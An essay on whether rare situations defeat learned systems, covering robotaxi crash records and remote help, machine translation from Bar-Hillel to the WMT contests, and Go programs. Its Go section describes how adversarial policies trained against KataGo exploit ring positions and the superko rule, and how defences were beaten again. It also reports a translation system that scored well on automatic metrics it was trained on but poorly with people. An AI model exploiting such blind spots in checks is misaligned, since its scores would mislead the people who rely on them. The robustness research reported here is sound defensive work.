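Tesla comes closer to relying on learning alone, since its robotaxis use cameras and an end-to-end network, without lidar or radar. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a safety monitor in each. Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. By mid-February it had reported a total of 14 crashes to the regulator, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). On 3 September it put its first Cybercabs into service, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). These have no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger can't take over in an emergency.

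In its letter to Markey, Tesla said that its remote operators can advise a car, change its path, nudge it forwards or backwards, and restart its systems. As a last resort they can drive it, but they may take control only when it is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Tesla's operators therefore have more control than Waymo's, although its cars have fewer of the other supports. The service also keeps to certain areas and runs only from 6 a.m. to midnight.

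Tesla released its first robotaxi safety report in October 2026. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written news brief in Chinese, the report covered 4.99 million km (3.1 million miles) up to 18 October. Tesla said nobody had been injured, no airbag had gone off, and no car had hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over the same distance.

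Tesla's record looks less perfect in the crash reports it files with NHTSA, the federal regulator. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 24 driverless crashes up to the end of September. One led to an injury that required hospital treatment. Another 19 crashes happened with monitors aboard, and two of those caused injuries.

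Much of the difference may come from what each side counts. A report on driverless rides would leave out testing and the injuries that occurred with monitors in the car. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight Cybercab crashes in two months. But Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that both crashes with injuries happened in faster tests with a driver aboard. The four crashes during driverless taxi service happened at about 5 mph or less.

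That leaves the driverless injury in Motorhead's count, which appears to be from a crash in Dallas in September 2026. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* gives the official description. A Model Y with two riders drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, and one rider later "alleged they sought medical care". Tesla filed this as a minor injury with hospitalisation. If Tesla's safety report counts only injuries that the company has confirmed, or only crashes that reached the police, it could leave out this crash and still report zero. That would explain the discrepancy, but the news brief doesn't say which injuries or crashes the report counts.

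One injury more or less matters little in judging Tesla's safety. If human drivers would average nine injury crashes over the same distance, they would have one or none only about once in 800 tries, so Tesla's record looks better than average even with the pothole injury included. There are better reasons for caution. The estimate of nine is Tesla's own, and a fair comparison would have to leave out human driving between midnight and 6 a.m., when the service is closed. The news brief also lists California, where Tesla can't offer paid driverless rides, so some of the miles may have had an employee aboard. Waymo argues that such miles hide weaknesses because a supervisor can smooth over a difficult moment without noticing. And 3.1 million miles is too short a distance to judge the risk of severe crashes. At the human rate used for Waymo's cities, average drivers would have a 52% chance of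 driving that far without a serious injury or death.

Motorhead's title isn't well supported either. Companies have to report minor bumps that human drivers wouldn't report. Teoh and colleagues thought 22% of the crashes they examined might merit a call to the police. If the same share applies to Tesla, about five of its 24 crashes were that serious. At the rate of 4.06 per million miles, human drivers would have had about eight such crashes in the 2 million driverless miles that Motorhead attributes to Tesla.

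Motorhead also says crashes have grown faster than mileage. There were nine from May to July and 15 in August and September. But Tesla's driverless total was only 380,000 miles on 22 July and had reached a million by early September, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. By those figures, the crash rate fell from very roughly 18 per million miles to 10. Some of the crashes also aren't evidence about Tesla's software. In both crashes that Tesla reported for June, other drivers caused the collision while the Tesla was stationary, as EVwire pointed out.

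By December Tesla was claiming 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that this might include supervised driving. It probably does, unless the fleet has grown very fast, because going from 3.1 million to 10 million in six and a half weeks would take more than a million driverless miles a week. In late October, Elon Musk declared victory over Waymo because Tesla had driven more in Austin for one week, but Waymo was still driving seven times as much nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

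The crashes under remote control reveal more about learning alone. Motorhead found five in which a Tesla operator was driving the car remotely, three of them after the monitors began to leave. In four of the five, the car had already stopped or couldn't continue by itself. One of Tesla's filings is formally classified as a remote-operator collision, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, contain no such case.

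The network contributed to those collisions only indirectly. It got stuck, and a Tesla operator had to take over. This is also a failure of Koopman's fourth condition, and a more direct one than Waymo's school bus case, because the operator was moving the car when it crashed.

Tesla may also lack some of the protection that Waymo gets from its checks. In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos as evidence, and the agency hasn't decided whether to investigate further. If the allegation is true, the cars are breaking a rule that engineers could enforce fairly easily with a map of the zones, their hours and a fixed cap on speed.

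### Has the help claim held?

A purely learned system in general use would refute the help claim, but neither Waymo nor Tesla has one. Waymo uses human help, restricted conditions and parts that aren't learned. Tesla has removed more of these supports but still depends on restricted areas and on people who can drive its cars remotely. The claim has therefore held for driving up to December 2026.

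The prediction was easy to get right, because any one of the three supports satisfies it. Koopman's version, from July 2026, mostly described services that already existed. Even John Krafcik, then the head of Waymo, expected lasting limits in 2018. Marcus deserves credit for asking for mixed systems long before that, though he wanted rules to handle the outliers, and Waymo doesn't do that.

Companies' use of these supports also doesn't prove that they need them. Keeping seventy people on duty is an inexpensive precaution for a fleet of 3,000 cars, and Waymo might do it even if its cars could manage without them. The power cut is the best evidence of need. The cars could still drive when the answers came late, but enough of them got stuck that Waymo had to stop the service. This suggests that the cars needed the assistants to keep traffic moving, which is a weaker requirement than needing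 them to prevent crashes.

Many engineers would reply that the supports are temporary. Waymo has already replaced many hand-designed modules with large networks. It told Markey that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile, and that it expected this to continue. Tesla moved its monitors from the front seat to a chase car, then kept only occasional remote control. A few years of progress like this could leave very little for people to do.

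Nobody has published the trend in requests for remote help. Waymo gave no figures for any year, and May Mobility, another robotaxi company, declined to share its own because they change so quickly. Waymo arranged for more remote help after the freeway incidents of May 2026, as one would expect if new kinds of road raise new questions for the cars. If the tail of rare situations is as heavy as Mobileye assumes, each further cut in requests will take much more data than the last.

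Even a steep fall in requests per mile wouldn't necessarily mean fewer assistants. If the rate halves while the fleet drives three times as far, the company needs 50% more of them. It also has to staff for the busiest hour, and the next power cut may affect several thousand cars instead of one thousand. Outsiders would need the number of answered requests per thousand miles, for each city over several years, to find out whether human help is disappearing. Markey's office says he will propose reporting requirements for remote assistance, which could make these figures available.

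## Did rare words, meanings and languages defeat machine translation?

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist in Jerusalem, claimed in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) that no "existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out what "pen" means in a short story he told. A boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers choose the enclosure without thinking, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen.

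Other researchers hoped that a program could work out a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered with two sentences that use the same words. In "The pen was in the inkstand" the pen is for writing, but in "The inkstand was in the pen" it is an enclosure, and a reader needs to know how big these things are to tell which is meant. When colleagues asked why nobody could give the machine this knowledge, Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia". He thought this "utterly chimerical" because people can infer endless facts that they have never stored. For example, anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine.

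Bar-Hillel did not know how often such sentences occurred, and accepted that a whole article might not contain one. But he argued that as long as they sometimes occurred, a translation service that promised human quality would have to employ a human post-editor to correct the machine's output. He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, "with a few percent remaining beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". This long-tail argument contains a barrier claim, a delay claim and a help claim.

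Bar-Hillel's sentence was circulating before he published it in this form. Masterman (1959), who led a language research group in Cambridge, noted that he could clearly construct many more such examples. She thought the obvious policy was to find out what they had in common and deal with that. The two disagreed about whether rare cases have anything in common, and the mathematics of rare cases also depends on this.

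Most translation programs of the time used hand-written dictionaries and rules. Bar-Hillel criticised these, but his longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, also criticised the "overestimation of statistics". According to Asia Times, a demonstration with carefully chosen Russian sentences in the 1950s raised hopes far too high, and a critical report to the US government a decade later led to drastic cuts in funding. For the next 30 years, Bar-Hillel seemed to have been right about the hand-built systems.

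### The case against neural translation

By 2017 Google and others had switched to neural networks trained on sentences paired with their translations. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared these systems with older statistical ones, which assembled translations from phrases found in existing translations. The six challenges were unfamiliar subject matter, the amount of training data, rare words, long sentences, matching each word to its counterpart in the translation, and searching for the best output.

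Neural systems that split words into pieces handled extremely rare words better than a critic might have expected. They outperformed statistical systems on these words, although they still had trouble with rare words that take many different endings. Unfamiliar subject matter was a more serious problem. On text unlike their training data, the neural systems could "completely sacrifice adequacy for the sake of fluency", producing smooth sentences that had little to do with the original. Koehn and Knowles tested the systems of 2017 and didn't predict that these weaknesses would last.

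The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a broader criticism in *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, published in The Atlantic in January 2018. One of his tests, which the blog post *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018) reprints, describes a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". French words for "his" and "her" agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so both cars come out as "sa voiture". A good translator notices that the contrast is the point of the sentence and adds a word or two to say whose car is whose.

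Hofstadter also tried German and a passage of what he called "educated, lively Chinese" by the playwright Yang Jiang. *Don't blame Google Translate*, a reply on the blog Language Log, remarked that he was criticising the program for not translating as well as he did. An expert translator is a reasonable comparison for Hofstadter's argument, which was that the program didn't understand what it translated. It is a demanding standard for a free service whose users would often have no translation without it.

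Repeating these tests today would prove little. The examples of the pen and the two cars have been on the web for years, along with explanations of the right answer, so a current system may have been trained on them. New texts make a better test, and Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the best systems still have trouble with gender on such texts in some language pairs. The difficulty behind Hofstadter's French example therefore hasn't entirely gone away. Specialist terms and non-standard spelling or grammar also still cause errors.

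### Four ways to shorten the tail

Early neural systems had a fixed list of perhaps 50,000 words and treated any other word as unknown. Engineers got around this by splitting rare words into pieces. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single letters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring units that occur together most often. After tens of thousands of joins, common words are whole and rare ones remain in parts. A system that has never seen the German word "Zahnarzttermin" (dentist's appointment) may still be able to translate it using "Zahn" (tooth), "Arzt" (doctor) and "Termin" (appointment). Splitting is less useful for names and idioms, whose parts don't reveal the meaning.

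Back-translation deals with a shortage of translated sentence pairs. Suppose a developer wants to translate English into Icelandic and has few pairs but plenty of Icelandic text. The developer first trains a rough Icelandic-to-English system and runs it on the Icelandic text. It might turn "Hesturinn er í hesthúsinu" (the horse is in the stable) into "Horse is in horse house". The developer then trains the English-to-Icelandic system with this bad English as the input and the original Icelandic as the correct answer, so the system learns to write real Icelandic, including words that never appeared in the original pairs. The method depends on the rough system preserving most of the meaning.

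Developers can also train one model on many languages. The Belarusian word for milk, "malako", resembles the Ukrainian "moloko", and much of the grammar is similar too. A model trained on thousands of Ukrainian sentences about milk therefore needs far fewer Belarusian ones.

The fourth method, pretraining on general text, comes closest to answering Bar-Hillel. Before or alongside any training in translation, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of ordinary text. Some of that text is about toddlers, toys and playpens, and a model that predicts it well has learned something about which objects fit inside others. This gives the model a sort of universal encyclopedia that nobody had to write. It has gaps, especially in rare, isolated facts, but choosing the right meaning of "pen" doesn't require obscure facts.

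Of the four methods, only back-translation works mainly by adding examples. The other three let a system apply what it has learned from common words, larger languages or ordinary prose to cases that were rare or absent in its training data. Masterman's advice was sound, although systems learned in training most of the common features that she had hoped to identify by hand.

### How do systems compare with human translators?

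The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest in which many systems translate the same new texts. To make the 2025 texts harder, the organisers used a model that predicts how difficult a text will be to translate, and kept the hardest news articles, social media posts and video transcripts. The transcripts came from speech recognition software and contained its mistakes. In most language pairs, professional annotators marked the errors in each translation and then scored it from 0 to 100, without being told to prefer human translations.

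| WMT25 language pair | Best system | Claude 4 | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 88.8 | 82.8 |
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| English to Chinese | 88.4 | 86.9 | 82.1 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 83.2 | 92.6 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 79.3 | 89.2 |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 53.0 | 83.1 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 47.8 | 87.5 |
| English to Maasai | 9.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 |

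Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that included them. In the other nine, at least one system did better than the human translations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest system overall.

One of those nine pairs, English to Maasai, hardly counts as a success for machines. Kocmi and colleagues call the output largely unusable and say that systems often wrote Swahili instead. The human translation also scored below 10, and the annotators agreed with one another less than they did for any other language. The scores may therefore reflect the annotators or the human translator as much as the systems. That leaves eight pairs in which a machine clearly beat the human translation.

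Different people scored each language, so scores aren't directly comparable across languages, but each system can be compared with the human translation of the same texts. Claude 4 scored about 5 points above the human translation in Chinese and 40 points below it in Icelandic. Of the 18 systems that annotators rated in Icelandic, 12 scored below 50, while no system rated in Chinese scored below 70. The choice of system therefore matters much more for a language with little text.

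Translation quality depends on more than the amount of text in a language. Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, has little training data of its own, but Gemini did slightly better than the human translator. Training the same model on Hindi, a close relative with far more text, probably helped. Icelandic has no such close relative among the larger languages.

The human scores may not reflect translators' best work. Tom Kocmi, one of the organisers, told Slator that claims of human parity are unreliable, and that the translators work under time pressure, get tired and may not use machine output as a starting point. They are professionals, but their work isn't checked as thoroughly as a sworn translation or a published novel would be. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human-translated passages from earlier WMT contests, depending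 on the language pair. The human translation ranked first in five of six pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three pairs in 2024. So machines have overtaken competent translators working in a hurry in at least some languages, but it is less clear whether they match careful translators who have an editor.

### The 2026 ratings

Human translators seemed to pull ahead again in 2026, but their average score can't be compared fairly with the machines' averages. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the results from the published ratings for 16 language pairs and found that human translation from scratch came first among 44 systems. The human average covered only six of those pairs, including Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, in which human translators had already won the year before, while a machine's average covered all 16.

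Comparing scores on the same passages is more informative. On 1,363 passages, a collection of machine translations entered by Kanojia and colleagues scored 78.0, and the human translations scored 83.7. Across the whole contest, that collection scored about 6 points below the six strongest systems. If the gap was similar on those 1,363 passages, the strongest systems roughly matched the human translators.

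The difficult material was much the same as in 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, scored 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those that came with video or screenshots. Faulty transcripts probably explain part of the gap, since annotators judged the translation against the original video.

Kanojia and colleagues also found that some translations came out in the wrong language. They had seven models produce up to 26 versions of each document and used automatic quality scores to choose the best. A language-detection program flagged the chosen version for 154 of the 3,277 documents, nine of them wrongly. Most of the rest were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian when the task had asked for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. This happened with 63 of the 198 documents meant to be in Belarusian. A human translator would be unlikely to deliver Russian when asked for Kazakh, and a reader who knew only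 Kazakh couldn't use the result.

The errors came partly from the scoring programs, because correct translations were often available to choose from. These programs are poor at choosing between good translations. On the 2025 data, they picked the one of two that human annotators preferred only 56% to 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They also miss some rare errors almost entirely. When Kim and colleagues replaced names in the human reference translations, for example changing the painter Vicente Siso to Pablo Picasso, none of the scoring programs reliably detected the change.

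This matters because developers use such scores to train and select their systems. In 2025 Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system trained on automatic scores, ranked first by those scores in all but one language pair, but human annotators ranked it lower in most pairs. They gave it 3.2 out of 100 in Egyptian Arabic, probably because it wrote the standard Arabic used in newspapers, as many systems did. Educated Egyptians can read standard Arabic, so the low score reflects a failure to follow the task more than a loss of meaning.

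Adding a penalty for the wrong language removed all the cases that Kanojia and colleagues had found. An automatic check was enough because someone had noticed the problem and could describe it, which isn't true of errors that nobody has looked for. The model used to pick WMT's hard texts has a similar limit, since it was trained on earlier quality ratings and can only detect difficulties like those in its training data.

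### How did the four predictions do?

Bar-Hillel's barrier claim has failed for ordinary text between well-resourced languages. His standard was quality comparable to a qualified human translator's, without a post-editor. The best systems have reached it in at least eight language pairs, on texts that WMT's organisers chose for their difficulty, although the human translators worked in a hurry. His phrase "the foreseeable future" was reasonable, and he was right for several decades, but he was wrong that no imaginable program could do it. The claim remains open for languages with very little text, such as Maasai. WMT has since added Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, which also have very little text, to its contest.

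The delay claim was right about the promoters of the 1950s, who thought good translation would arrive soon, but it fits neural translation poorly. Koehn and Knowles noted in 2017 that Google, the translation company Systran and the World Intellectual Property Organization had already adopted neural translation, although they also found that it could produce fluent nonsense on unfamiliar subjects. Developers of driverless cars had to reduce rare failures before they could remove the driver, but translation companies could release their systems first and improve them later.

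The claim that learned systems need help has failed for everyday use. Anyone can paste a letter into a chatbot and get a usable translation without a human editor. Some of the best systems in the 2026 contest use language models to check their translations. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that generates a series of candidate translations, then has language models compare them in pairs and vote. This extra stage means the system isn't purely learned in the strict sense, but nobody has to write the rules of Kazakh or correct the output.

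People still edit machine translations, however. WMT (2026) encouraged its human translators to start from machine output, the partnership Bar-Hillel recommended in 1960. The automatic judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked post-edited translations higher than those written from scratch, with average ranks of 1.3 and 13.3, but human annotators preferred the ones written from scratch.

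The claim that some failures would remain has held. The clearest example is output in the wrong language, which people easily avoid. Other failures are less distinctive of machines. Kim and colleagues found additions that the original didn't support in every set of human translations they examined, although critics often complain about language models inventing content.

### Why could translation live with its errors?

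Human translators make serious errors far more often than human drivers have serious crashes. In the 2026 ratings, translations written from scratch by people contained about three major errors per ten passages. Drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about one injury crash per 265,000 miles. A translation system can therefore match people while making mistakes often, and developers need only a few hundred passages to see whether it does, while a carmaker needs millions of miles to compare its system with human drivers.

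Most translation errors also do little harm. A tourist who gets a strange translation of a menu may order the wrong dish. Readers can often work out the meaning from context, as they could with the two French cars, or ask for another version. A post-editor can also correct a contract before anyone signs it, whereas driving decisions in traffic can't wait for review.

These advantages depend on somebody noticing the error. Bar-Hillel saw this danger in the specialised glossaries of his time. If a Russian word in chemistry papers almost always has the same English equivalent, the glossary will be wrong in the exceptional case, but the sentence will still make sense, so the post-editor will have no reason to suspect it. Neural systems have made this problem more general because their output is nearly always fluent. A reader can work out the meaning of a garbled sentence about a drug, but can't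 tell when a fluent one has lost the word "not".

Medical instructions therefore have more in common with driving than with menus. The WMT ratings are weak evidence about them, because the organisers chose subjects that annotators could judge without specialist knowledge. The samples are also too small, with about 400 ratings per system for each language pair in 2025. Even if these had covered 400 separate passages and found no dangerous errors, the rule of three would show only that such errors occur in fewer than about one passage in 130. Until a hospital has checked far more translations than that, it needs a post-editor to compare every sentence with the original, which uses up much of the time the machine saved.

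## Did unfamiliar positions defeat game-playing systems?

If unlimited practice can remove rare failures anywhere, it should do so in board games. A Go program can play a game to the end and count the points, so it can check its own work far more easily than a hospital can check a translation. The rules don't change, a simulator reproduces them exactly, and a lost practice game wastes only electricity. In self-play, where a program plays copies of itself, practice can continue for as long as the developers can pay for computers. Self-play also produces strange positions that no human player has recorded.

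### How long did people expect Go to take?

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A connected group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A computer can examine only a tiny share of the possible positions. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people often named Go as the game in which humans would keep beating computers.

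| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist, 1997: it may take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go | It took 19 years |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, designer of Deep Blue, 2007: a program of world-champion level within ten years, through brute-force search | Right about the date, wrong about the method |
| Rémi Coulom, author of a leading Go program, 2014: maybe ten years | It took two |
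| Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, February 2016: he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1 | He lost 1–4 |

Hut and Coulom hedged, but both expected a much longer wait. None of the four made a long-tail argument. Pessimists about Go mostly pointed to the number of positions and the difficulty of judging them, so their errors are only indirect evidence against worries about rare cases.

AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, lost the fourth game of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol to an unexpected move. Lee wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the middle of the board. DeepMind said afterwards that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000. The program replied badly, and its estimate of its own winning chances stayed near 70% for several moves before dropping sharply. The move surprised the professional commentators too, so this isn't a case that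 people handle easily.

Later versions of AlphaGo were much stronger. One beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017. AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play without any human games, beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and shogi.

Gary Marcus pointed out in 2018 that these programs combine learning with search that people wrote by hand. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A separate procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, then chooses a move by playing out possible continuations under the exact rules. The programs therefore weren't purely learned, but the network is strong even without search. In KataGo, a later program of the same type, the network alone plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. With search, KataGo is far better than any human.

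### Beating KataGo without playing well

David Wu released the Go program KataGo in 2019, and many professionals practise with it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones that searched more.

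The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. The pass ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. A hand-written restriction on passing stopped this, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained a second adversary against the restricted version. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, while the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network typically puts its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before the adversary captures the whole ring, often until one move before.

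More search, measured in visits, helped KataGo only a little. Each visit adds about one position to the tree of possible continuations. About 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

A search of ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and the adversary otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

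Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the study, learned the trick from the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent. Other people have used the same trick to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

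Wu explained the cause in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of a follow-up study. Rings seldom arise in self-play, so the network gets too little practice with them, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough. There are also a great many kinds of ring, which differ in size, in how many empty points each group has left, and in whether the group inside is alive, among other things. Wu, who developed the program that lost, was making the long-tail argument. The program could play unlimited practice games, but two copies of it rarely had a reason to build a ring, so most of the extra games repeated the same kinds of positions.

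In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that a rule of thumb for judging whether a group is safe works for ordinary groups but fails for loops. Beginners get this wrong too, but they usually understand after one explanation.

### Three defences, each beaten again

Wu started adding positions with rings to KataGo's training in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of the self-play games began from these positions. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against an improved version that used only 32 visits. But after further training against that version, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

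Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They thought Go should be an easy game to defend because the programs are far better than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and playing well already requires coping with an opponent who wants to win.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | KataGo's visits |
|---|---|---|
| Training on selected ring positions, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
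| The same, with more positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different kind of network | 78% | 65,536 |

For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. The final version beat all earlier attackers but was still vulnerable to the ninth. They then trained a separate attacker that had never met the intermediate versions. It used less than 5% of the defender's computing power and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

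The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which mostly combines information from neighbouring points, whereas a ring can stretch across half the board. The researchers trained a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, until it played at the level of top professionals. It also lost to rings. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

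These attacks used rings of different sizes with different shapes inside. People find them all about equally easy to handle, but a defence against one often failed against the next. The defences made attacks require more computing, and stopping any one known attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. Faster ways of finding attacks might therefore produce a much sturdier program, but nobody has shown how many attacks it would need to train against.

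Later work has reduced the problem. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues built a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games that started from positions already containing a ring, the old adversary beat an ordinary network 70% of the time and this mixed network 24% of the time. The team didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, and every defence in the earlier studies also seemed to work until someone trained a new attacker against it.

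KataGo now has transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they misread complicated fights less often, but it doesn't mention rings. Wu says in the Go Magic interview that added examples have corrected KataGo's judgment of the vast majority of positions it used to misjudge, but he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved".

### Dota and StarCraft

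Video game players have found weaknesses in game-playing systems without training a program to look for them. In August 2017, OpenAI's bot for one-on-one matches in Dota 2, a fantasy battle game, beat leading professionals. Within days, other players had learned to beat it by leading its computer-controlled soldiers on a chase around the map while its tower fell.

Its successor, OpenAI Five, controlled a whole team and beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days, and 3,193 teams won 42 of 7,257 games, or 0.6%. Those wins came from only 29 teams. The matches used only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, which kept out many unfamiliar situations.

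DeepMind's AlphaStar won its first ten games of StarCraft II against two professionals. In January 2019 one of them, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, beat it in a live game by repeatedly landing a few units in its base. Each time, AlphaStar turned its whole army around to deal with them. Unlike the version that won the earlier games, this one could not see the entire map at once, which may have contributed to the defeat.

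DeepMind's next version trained in a "league" that included programs trained only to find flaws in the main ones. It reached the top 0.2% of ranked human players. The league was much better practice than simple self-play, but a high ranking doesn't show how the system would do against an attacker trained against the finished version.

### Two failure rates for one program

A program has one failure rate in ordinary play and another against an opponent who searches for its weak spot:

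ordinary failure rate = sum over all kinds of position of (how often the kind arises × how often the program fails in it)

failure rate against an attacker ≈ the highest failure rate among the kinds that the attacker can bring about

Suppose a ring arises in one of every 100,000 ordinary games, and the program loses 97% of the games with a ring. It then loses about one ordinary game in 100,000 because of rings, but an attacker who can build a ring every time will win 97% of games. If the program played 300,000 ordinary games without such a loss, the rule of three would put a limit on how often rings defeat it in ordinary games, but not on how often the attacker wins. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses in three years of public use.

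In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1. He lost the first game badly and then won twice, according to 강 (2026), *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* doesn't mention that Shin had a handicap. He started each game with two extra stones, which 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts at about 17 points. KataGo also had only 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours per game. In the one game 羊城晚报 describes, he played cautiously to protect his lead.

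The best player in the world needed a two-stone handicap to win a short series by ordinary means, while Pelrine, an amateur who knew about the ring, could give the program nine stones and win. Pelrine played an older KataGo without the later training, but that version was already far stronger than any human in normal play.

Road statistics measure how often robotaxis fail when nobody is trying to make them fail, since other drivers rarely try to. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The cars' crash rates did not show how easy that would be. For a program that must read messages from strangers, as many AI agents do, the failure rate when people are trying to make it fail matters much more.

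### Can AI play a game it hasn't practised?

In Go, the positions were unfamiliar but the rules stayed the same. Older systems often did badly when the rules changed too. In 2017, researchers at the company Vicarious slightly raised the paddle in the Atari game Breakout, and a network that had mastered the original game played very badly. Marcus cited the result the following year.

KataGo has a similar weakness involving the superko rule, which forbids a player to recreate an earlier board position. An attacker from the second study gets KataGo to give up two stones in a place where the rule prevents it from capturing one back. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo had trained with the rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids. But when Wu switched the rule on and off in these positions, the network's predictions didn't change. The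 rule almost never matters, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it.

General models, which nobody trains specifically for one game, started out much weaker. In August 2025 Google's Kaggle held a chess tournament for eight of them. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against Grok 4, but Kimi K2 lost its match because it kept failing to produce legal moves. Although these models had been trained on a lot of text about chess, any basic chess program would have beaten them.

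A harder test of unfamiliarity is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Later levels combine the rules in new ways. *Schema* (2026) gives the scoring method, which compares a program with people playing for the first time:

credit for a completed level = (human's number of actions ÷ program's number of actions)², up to 1.15

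Later levels count for more, and no game can score above 100%. A program that completes every level but takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, so a low score can result from taking extra actions as well as from failing to complete levels.

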